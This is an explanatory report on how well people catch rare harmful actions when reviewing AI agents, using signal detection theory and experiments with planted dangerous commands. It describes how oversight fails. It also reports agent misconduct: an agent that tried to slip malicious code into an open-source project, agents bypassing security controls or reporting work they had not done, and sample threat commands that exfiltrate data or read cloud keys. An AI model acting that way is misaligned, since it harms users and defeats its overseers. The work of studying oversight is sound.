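# Human attention when reviewing long streams of mostly harmless AI agent actions

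## What the reviewer is asked to do, and how success is measured

In human review of AI agent actions, a person approves or checks what an AI agent does. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of almost a million agent actions. The reviewer's job is to catch harmful actions, such as a command that wipes a database or a message that leaks a password.

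The job is hard because almost all of the actions are harmless. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for up to two hours and report its rare irregular jumps. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that rules like this assume oversight is feasible but don't look closely at how people do it.

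### What a stream of actions looks like

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the date format on a web shop's invoices. Twelve of its actions might run as follows (the excerpt is invented):

```
 1  read    src/billing/invoice.py
 2  search  "strftime" in src/
 3  run     pytest tests/billing         -> 2 tests fail
 4  edit    src/billing/invoice.py       -> 3 lines changed
 5  run     pytest tests/billing         -> error: no space left on device
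 6  run     du -sh /tmp/* /srv/shop/*    -> lists folder sizes
 7  run     rm -rf /tmp/pytest-cache
 8  run     rm -rf /srv/shop/old-exports
 9  run     pytest tests/billing         -> all tests pass
10  edit    CHANGELOG.md                 -> 1 line added
11  run     git commit -am "Fix invoice date format"
12  run     git push origin invoice-dates
```

Action 8 is the harmful one. Its command, `rm -rf`, permanently deletes a folder and everything in it, and this folder holds the shop's only copies of last year's invoices. Action 7 uses the same command harmlessly, on temporary files. A reviewer couldn't tell the two apart from the text alone and would have to know or check what the folder contains. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's goal,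 plan and previous actions.

One harmful action in twelve is also a far higher rate than a reviewer would normally see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. Of its 98 actions over 22 minutes, only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed the chat account it was using, and it sent its question to the wrong person. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A reviewer would have had to find those two actions among the 98, and neither looks like an emergency.

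### Four review jobs

People tend to use "human oversight" for several different jobs: approving each action before it runs, watching the session live, reading the log afterwards, or checking only the finished work.

| Job | Does the item stay on screen? | Who sets the pace? | Can the reviewer still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Yes, until the reviewer answers | The reviewer, while the agent stands idle | Yes |
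| Watching a live session | No, newer output replaces it | The agent | Only by interrupting in time |
| Reading the log afterwards | Yes | The reviewer | No, only repair or contain it |
| Checking the finished work | Yes, but only what ended up in the product | The reviewer | Yes for faults in the product, no for damage done along the way |

Approval works through a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts: a sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, and a setting that turns every prompt off. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and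 that the share was above 40% by their 750th session. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Approving every action is therefore becoming the exception in one of the most popular coding agents, though it has not disappeared. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% said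 they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely.

In live watching, the agent sets the pace. By the time a watcher has taken in action 8, the folder is gone, and the watcher can only prevent what the agent would have done next. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make this a general condition of oversight. The evidence has to reach the overseer early enough, and an intervention that still works has to be available. Classic laboratory research on vigilance resembles this job more closely than it resembles the other three. In the task that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend in *Beyond detection rate*, pictures follow one another at 0.8 seconds each, and the participant must notice the few that last 1.12 seconds. A permission prompt stays open until somebody answers it, so results from such tasks may not apply to approval.

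It is hard to tell how much developers watch agents live. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely did, and then mostly at a glance. A year later, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but that answer could also cover glancing. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work for *The Work Behind Delegation* and had to list "Wait" as a stage of supervision separate from "Monitor". In Wu and colleagues' survey, more developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

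Logs get the least attention. Only 20% of the surveyed developers kept or audited records of what their agents did, though these records often contain evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed agent runs and found that 72% of them contained evidence against the error before the failure. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong.

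The interviewed developers said the most about checking the finished work, and 56% of surveyed developers inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed in the code. For the web shop, the diff would look perfect, with three corrected lines and a changelog entry. It would not show the missing invoices, because the agent deleted them along the way. Developers who check the finished work carefully do not seem to be more careful at other stages. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

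### Hits, misses and false alarms

One way to score how well people do these jobs comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on the senses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI. The signal is what the reviewer should catch, here a harmful action, and each decision has one of four outcomes.

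| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct pass |

When a reviewer lets a harmless action through, psychologists call it a "correct rejection", because the reviewer rejects the idea that a signal (here, a harmful action) is there. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops.

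The theory assumes that every action leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so a harmless deletion can look worse than a harmful one. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for harmful actions further up the suspicion scale than the curve for harmless ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer says "stop". Sensitivity depends on what the reviewer knows and can see. The criterion is more like a policy, which people adjust according to the consequences each kind of mistake has for them.

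Both d′ and the criterion can be calculated from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. For curves of equal width, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A reviewer with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of about 3.3. The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is about 0.4 for this reviewer. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards letting actions pass.

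A hit rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill, because anyone can reach 100% by refusing every action. A second reviewer who also catches 90% of harmful actions but stops 30% of harmless ones has a d′ of only 1.8. If complaints about needless interruptions lead the first reviewer to demand more evidence and stop only 0.1% of harmless actions, their hit rate drops from 90% to about 60%, even though their d′, and so their ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, is unchanged.

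When detection gets worse, the false alarm rate can help show why. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. But if false alarms were already near zero, they have no room to fall, and the two causes look alike. Telling them apart matters because better information about the folder would help with a loss of sensitivity but might do nothing about a stricter criterion.

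### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, so the prevalence (the share of reviewed items that are signals) is 0.1%. Reading them at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours, so "the reviewer" would have to be a team. With the good scores from above, a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, the team would stop 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 209 stops, or about 1 in 23, would be correct.

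In general, with prevalence p, the chance that a stopped action is really harmful is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. For half of the stops to be right, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, which means stopping fewer than one harmless action in a thousand. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that false alarms were the factor limiting such software.

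The example also shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review. Even this very good team approves 9,791 of 10,000 actions, or 98%. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but a careful reviewer of mostly harmless actions would approve about the same share. Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but that comparison is suggestive at best, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Only a hit rate could settle whether users are reviewing carefully, and a company cannot calculate its hit rate from its ordinary records, because a miss looks like any other approval until somebody notices the damage.

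One way to define "reliable" oversight is by its results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly asks for a tangible effect on outcomes. By that standard the team does a lot of good, since it cuts the harmful actions that get through from ten a day to one. That still leaves 365 a year. Most companies would accept that if each one meant an hour of restoring files from a backup, but not if each one meant losing a folder of invoices with no second copy.

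The team could catch more by lowering its criterion. The table keeps d′ at 3.3 and changes nothing else.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong stops per day | Stops that are right | Harmful actions missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 3 in 8 | 1,470 |
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 1 in 23 | 365 |
| 16% | 99% | 1,560 | 1 in 160 | 37 |
| 55% | 99.97% | 5,500 | 1 in 550 | 1 |

The last rows are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the exact shape of the bell curves. Even so, a team this good would have to stop about half of all harmless actions to reach one miss a year, and the agents would then get little done. The table also overstates reviewers' performance because it holds d′ and the criterion constant. In practice, people detect less as a session goes on and miss more when signals are rare.

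Only some of the harm is irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, including ordinary ones such as emailing a customer. If one of the ten daily harmful actions cannot be undone, the team with the 90% hit rate misses about 37 of those a year. Reviewers also have to catch these actions before they run, because finding action 8 in the log the next morning counts as a hit but does not bring back the invoices.

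## How many harmful agent actions people catch in experiments

Researchers can measure the share of harmful actions that people catch by planting some and counting how many the reviewers stop. They cannot calculate this share from ordinary records.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested whether people catch harmful agent actions before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they did not work on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

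Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 13.6% hit rate, a company that faces ten harmful actions a day would miss about 3,150 a year, compared with 365 if its reviewers caught 90%.

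A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

It is hard to say how well the 13.6% carries over to real work. None of the testers' own code was at risk, and a developer whose own invoices are in the folder might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas the deletion in the web shop example looks just like a harmless one. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands, which matters because someone who does not know what a command does can read it carefully and still approve it. Anthropic calls the testers "paid developers" in the caption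 to its chart and "paid professional testers" in the text.

Participants got no warning, so the test is a fair imitation of a developer who answers prompts while thinking about something else, but not of a security reviewer, who would at least know what to look for.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could have come from two very different groups of people. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly everything, while the other six read nothing. Or perhaps everybody glances at the prompts and catches one dangerous command in seven. Looking for careful people and giving them the work would help a company only in the first case. A second dangerous command per tester would have helped to tell the two cases apart.

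Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their d′. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is about how often Claude Code users refuse prompts in practice, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused just 0.1%, their d′ was about 2, which means they could tell the difference fairly well but needed strong evidence before refusing. Both estimates assume that the testers read each prompt. Signal detection theory doesn't really apply to a tester who approves without reading.

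The fall in Anthropic's catch rate, from 17% early in the session to 5% after 50 prompts, may partly reflect which testers were still there, and not only flagging attention. The early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quicker clickers. Suppose one tester in five clicks fast and catches 5% of dangerous commands, the other four catch 20%, and nobody gets better or worse during the session. An early test would include everyone and give a catch rate of 17%. If only the fast clickers reached 50 prompts, a late test would give 5%. Decades of research on vigilance make some real decline likely, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or how it chose when to show it, so we can't tell from its figures how large the decline was.

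### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic presents the experiment alongside the 97% approval rate in real use, but the two measure different things. When harmful actions are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often people refuse harmless ones, so a careful team's rate would be about as high as a careless team's. If one action in a thousand is harmful and people go from catching 90% of harmful actions to catching 13.6%, the approval rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

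Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at roughly 93%, according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*. The rate has risen since then, which may mean that users have become less careful, but it would also rise if agents proposed fewer unwanted commands. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The experiment is much better evidence of careless review than the approval rate or its rise.

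### When people are looking for threats

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports a much higher share of threats caught in a browser game, where the average player caught two thirds of them. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake. They made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs, or about ten per run, and three or four of the commands in a typical run were threats.

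Results varied widely around the average. In 7% of cases, the player approved every command. In another 35%, the player caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The others caught every threat partly by refusing nearly every command.

Players also did much better on some threats than on others.

| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
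| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening the file with the cloud account's keys | 35.0% |

Players missed few destructive commands, but they also often blocked harmless ones. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes the results of an earlier build, much as action 7 in the web shop session deletes temporary files. They blocked a command that frees a network port 43% of the time, and one that points the project at the company's own package server 59% of the time. Many players seem to have reacted to what a command looked like without working out what it would do.

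Some commands had no right answer. For example, 46% of players approved a command that displays the settings file for the user's command line. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so the command exposes secrets on some machines and is harmless on others. The game counted it as a threat, and some programmers objected. The hit rate in any experiment of this sort depends on what it counts as harmful.

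The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that people catch five times as many threats when they play a game.

| | Anthropic's test | The browser game |
|---|---|---|
| How common were harmful commands? | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Did people know they should look for them? | No | Yes |
| What were people mainly doing? | Coding | Judging commands |
| What pressure were they under? | A coding task to get on with | A clock, a score and penalties |
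| How plain was the danger? | Clear | From obvious to well hidden |
| Who took part? | Paid testers | Volunteers who found the game online |
| Share caught | 13.6% | About two thirds |

Equally able reviewers could have produced both results. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands and wrongly blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. If reviewers with that d′ raised their criterion until they stopped only 1% of harmless commands, they would catch about 15% of the destructive ones, close to what Anthropic found. This is only an illustration, because `rm -rf dist/` was among the harmless commands that players blocked most, and Anthropic's commands were different. But it shows why the hit rate in a game full of threats does not predict the hit rate in ordinary work. Wauters gives the same caution and considers the figures most useful for comparing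 threats.

The game provides weak evidence about how the miss rate changes over time. Misses became less frequent over the first few commands, then more frequent towards the end of a run. Wauters suggests that players may have hurried as time ran out, so the increase may not be due to fatigue.

### Checking without finding the fault

Neither experiment shows much about what people do between seeing an agent's work and accepting it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded this closely for 36 programmers checking finished code. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, left a visible defect in another and left a silent defect in the third. The visible defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent defect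 did not affect the checks. The programmers had to get a pass before moving on, but they were told that a pass covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily spotted the visible defects, but they fixed 10 of the 36 silent ones (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

In 65 of the 71 attempts at a task with a silent defect, the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory pass, but much of it could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 23 attempts, the programmer did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent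 to check its own work. In 35 attempts, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect, but misread it in five of them.

A reviewer can therefore fail by not checking, by checking the wrong thing or by misunderstanding the result, so counting clicks or tests can give a misleading measure of diligence. Between the first and second rounds, the share of attempts with extra checking stayed at about 91%, while the share in which the programmer recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This improvement may have come from the results programmers had seen or from practice. One participant who had failed a task in the first round concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which is more reasonable to expect in an experiment than in ordinary work.

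Programmers' confidence ratings were almost no help in telling good reviews from bad ones. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%). In the first round, their average rating was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Time was a better guide. They spent 10.8 minutes per task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although fixing a defect takes time.

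Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Programmers fixed a larger share of silent defects when they had just seen the agent fail. They fixed 12 out of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came straight after a visible one, and 1 out of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to make people less attentive. But the 9% comes from six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with programmers fixing the silent defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% of the time in the hardest one. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a difference, but they call the evidence suggestive, and it seems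 no stronger than that.

Two thirds of the tasks in this study contained a defect, so the programmers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, put one manipulative feature in every task, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. They built 16 mock websites, one for each task. Their 22 participants each completed eight tasks themselves. In the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause it or reject what it was doing.

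People avoided 72% of manipulations when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over the 16 kinds. Avoidance of the pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, one of the largest gains. Avoidance improved for ten kinds, stayed the same for four and got worse for two, although the paper's text reports 14 improvements. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so the small changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

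When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people said no 66% of the time when they oversaw the agent and 59% of the time when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". They still avoided more traps while overseeing because they often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The agent, Operator, may also have helped, since it was the most robust of six agents in an earlier round of tests and sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation.

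These overseers seem to have become more willing to stop the agent (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms) without getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones (sensitivity). That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it normally causes false alarms. This experiment could not produce any, because every website contained a manipulation. In a stream of mostly harmless actions, people who stop the agent whenever it surprises them would be stopping it unnecessarily most of the time.

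### Harm that is hard to see

Anthropic's testers faced a clearly dangerous command, but many harmful actions are harder to recognize. The threat that players of the browser game missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 65% of them approved. This command runs whatever script the project has named "analyze". The script is usually harmless, but in the game it sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt, so players had the information they needed to spot the threat. Players missed 52.5% across three threats of this kind, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code. Wauters suspects that players did not read the log closely, though some may have read it without understanding it.

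Real incidents involve a similar mix of inattention and ignorance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was little or no review. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who saw only `python3 setup.py` and didn't know what the script contained could not have caught the problem by paying closer attention. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't measure how often careful users caught such commands.

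The most serious harm may also be the hardest to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users read short descriptions of agent failures, covering 23 types, and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Types rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Failures rated as both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done.

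These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether the raters would have missed the failures. People may also judge a failure more serious because it could go unnoticed. Still, the ratings fit the results of the browser game, where players caught the attempt to wipe a disk but let through the quiet theft of a key. If that pattern holds in practice, 13.6% may be too optimistic for the most serious kinds of harm.

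### A malicious change that a maintainer refused

People sometimes catch harmful agent actions outside experiments. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing several agents with access to the open internet. One of them tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts, caught and rejected the code. AISI's investigation has found no evidence of real-world harm.

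SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had warned the maintainer about the code. The student briefly doubted his conclusion, then tested the code again and confirmed it.

Human review succeeded here, but the maintainer's task was very different from answering permission prompts. The maintainer was judging one proposed change from a stranger, to their own project, and could take as long as they liked. We also can't estimate the hit rate from one success, especially as malicious changes that nobody notices do not appear in incident reports. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff found out what the agents were doing only when security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, about three days after the behaviour began.

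### Five causes that these studies cannot separate

Six of seven Anthropic testers approved a clearly dangerous command. At least five explanations fit this result, and the other studies give some support to each.

- Rarity. The testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Players of the browser game, who met one in every three commands, caught far more, but they also knew that they were supposed to look.
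- Time. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts did worst. They may have been tired, or they may have been faster clickers from the start.
- Trust. Every earlier prompt had been harmless. In the study of silent defects, one correct piece of work may have been enough to make programmers less watchful, though only six people were in that position.
- Lack of knowledge. Better programmers found more silent defects, and some commands reveal nothing about their effects. But knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not.
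- Low stakes. The testers had none of their own work to lose. One of the programmers who checked for silent defects explained that "these tasks felt low stakes", and the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied likewise adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action.

In Anthropic's test, these causes are present at the same time. A tester who approves the dangerous command at the sixtieth prompt has seen 59 harmless ones, has been reviewing for a while, has no reason to distrust the agent, may not recognise the command and will lose nothing if it runs. To measure the effect of each cause, researchers would have to change one at a time. For example, they could show the same command at a randomly chosen point in sessions of equal length, plant five dangerous commands in some sessions and one in others, or tell half of the testers what each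 command would do.

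## Why rare harmful actions are missed more often

Psychologists have studied one of these causes, rarity, on its own, using pictures instead of commands. They compare how many targets people miss when targets are common and when similar targets are rare. The rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. WBUR (2011) gives an example from the laboratory experiments of Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard. When 20 X-rays of bags containing guns or knives are mixed with 20 X-rays of harmless bags, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. When the same 20 are mixed into a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

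### Disks, luggage and mammograms

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind, run by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six disks and had to report whether one was slightly larger than the others. Depending on the condition, between 2% and 36% of rows contained a larger disk. When larger disks were more common, participants caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. Because both rates rose, participants had probably become more willing to say "yes" rather than better at seeing the difference.

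The disks appeared only briefly, as signals do for someone watching an agent live. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, an X-ray stays in view until the expert moves on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner therefore let people search each picture for as long as they liked in a 2005 experiment. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people still missed 30% of targets when only 1% of the pictures contained one, compared with 7% when half did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect with simulated luggage X-rays, and several attempts to get people to adopt a less strict criterion failed.

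Training does not seem to remove the effect either. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a 2013 experiment in which newly trained airport screeners checked five sets of bags. Banned items were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners found a larger share of them. Some of the improvement lasted into the fifth set, which is one argument for planting test items. Practice may have helped too, since the fourth set came late. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also missed fake IDs when these were rare.

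The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the caseload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the radiologists had missed in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

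The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. But a false alarm in the laboratory did not lead to further tests for a patient, and that alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report a cancer.

### The best criterion when harm is rare

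As harmful actions become rarer, a reviewer may be right to require stronger evidence before flagging one, because the same faint evidence is less likely to indicate real harm. Evans and colleagues give the example of a strange light in the sky: "Was that a flying saucer? Probably not."

Signal detection theory makes this exact. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more often a harmful action would leave the reviewer with a given impression than a harmless one would. Before looking, the odds that the action is harmful are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after looking are L times as high. Stopping the action is the better choice when the expected cost of letting it pass is greater than the expected cost of stopping it:

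L × [p/(1 − p)] × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm.

Rearranging this gives the best criterion. Say "stop" when

L > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The right-hand side is usually written β. If missing a harmful action is as bad as stopping a harmless one, β is 1 at 50% prevalence, so the reviewer should stop anything that looks more like a harmful action than a harmless one. At 0.1% prevalence β is 999, so the reviewer should stop an action only if a harmful action is at least 999 times as likely as a harmless one to give the same impression.

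To turn β into a hit rate, put the peak of the harmless bell curve at 0 on the suspicion scale and the peak of the harmful one at d′. If the curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio at point x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β gives the cut-off:

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

If a reviewer has a d′ of 2, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and 10% of actions are harmful, then β is 9 and ln(β) is about 2.2, so the cut-off is 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. This is just past the peak of the harmful curve, so the reviewer should let slightly more than half of the harmful actions through. The table shows the best policy for the same reviewer in other conditions.

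| Prevalence | A miss costs as much as | Best hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 false alarm | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 false alarm | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 false alarm | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1 false alarm | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1% | 100 false alarms | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 false alarms | 84% | 16% |

In a company with ten harmful actions among 10,000 a day, the policy in the fourth row would catch one harmful action every two weeks. Approving everything unread would be almost as good. If a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy's hit rate rises back to 44%. At 1,000 times as bad, it is the same as when half of all actions are harmful and both errors are equally bad.

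People in experiments become stricter when targets are rare, but by less than they should according to the formula. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people had a hit rate of 58% at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%, while their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. These figures give a d′ of about 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, so their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The criterion c rose from about 0.9 to 1.5, a little over half as much as it should have. Under the formula, it should rise by ln(9)/d′, or nearly 1, however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, provided that ratio stays the same. Calculating from group averages is rough, but the result counts against the idea that people simply overreact to rarity.

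### Reviewers' costs and the company's costs

Reviewers can act only on their own sense of how common harmful actions are and how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. For a developer, a false alarm delays the task immediately, while a miss may do no harm until weeks later, and then perhaps only to a colleague or a customer. If a miss harms the company 100 times as much as a false alarm but harms the reviewer only equally, then at 0.1% prevalence the best hit rate for the company is 44%, and the best for the reviewer is under 1%. Anthropic's testers, who had none of their own work at risk, may have been in a similar position.

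Some evidence suggests that people miss fewer rare targets when they are more motivated to find them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found the same for people's own motivation. Asking people to be careful seems less effective. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "no target" automatically, but those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

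The formula also leaves out the time spent reading. At 0.1% prevalence, ten of the 10,000 actions that the reviewer in the table receives each day are harmful. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, approving every action unread would be as bad as 1,000 false alarms a day. Reading them all with the best criterion would reduce this to about 720, or by about 0.03 of a false alarm per action. If a false alarm wastes one minute, reading an action saves less than two seconds on average, and most people need longer than that to read one.

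Under these assumptions, a developer who clicks through the prompts is making a reasonable choice if restoring files after a miss takes 100 minutes. If it takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, reading the prompts saves about 41 seconds per action, well more than the ten seconds spent reading. But a permission prompt for a mistake that is quick to fix can look just like one for a mistake that takes days to fix, and a developer who has learned to click through the first will probably click through the second.

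### Four explanations for the misses

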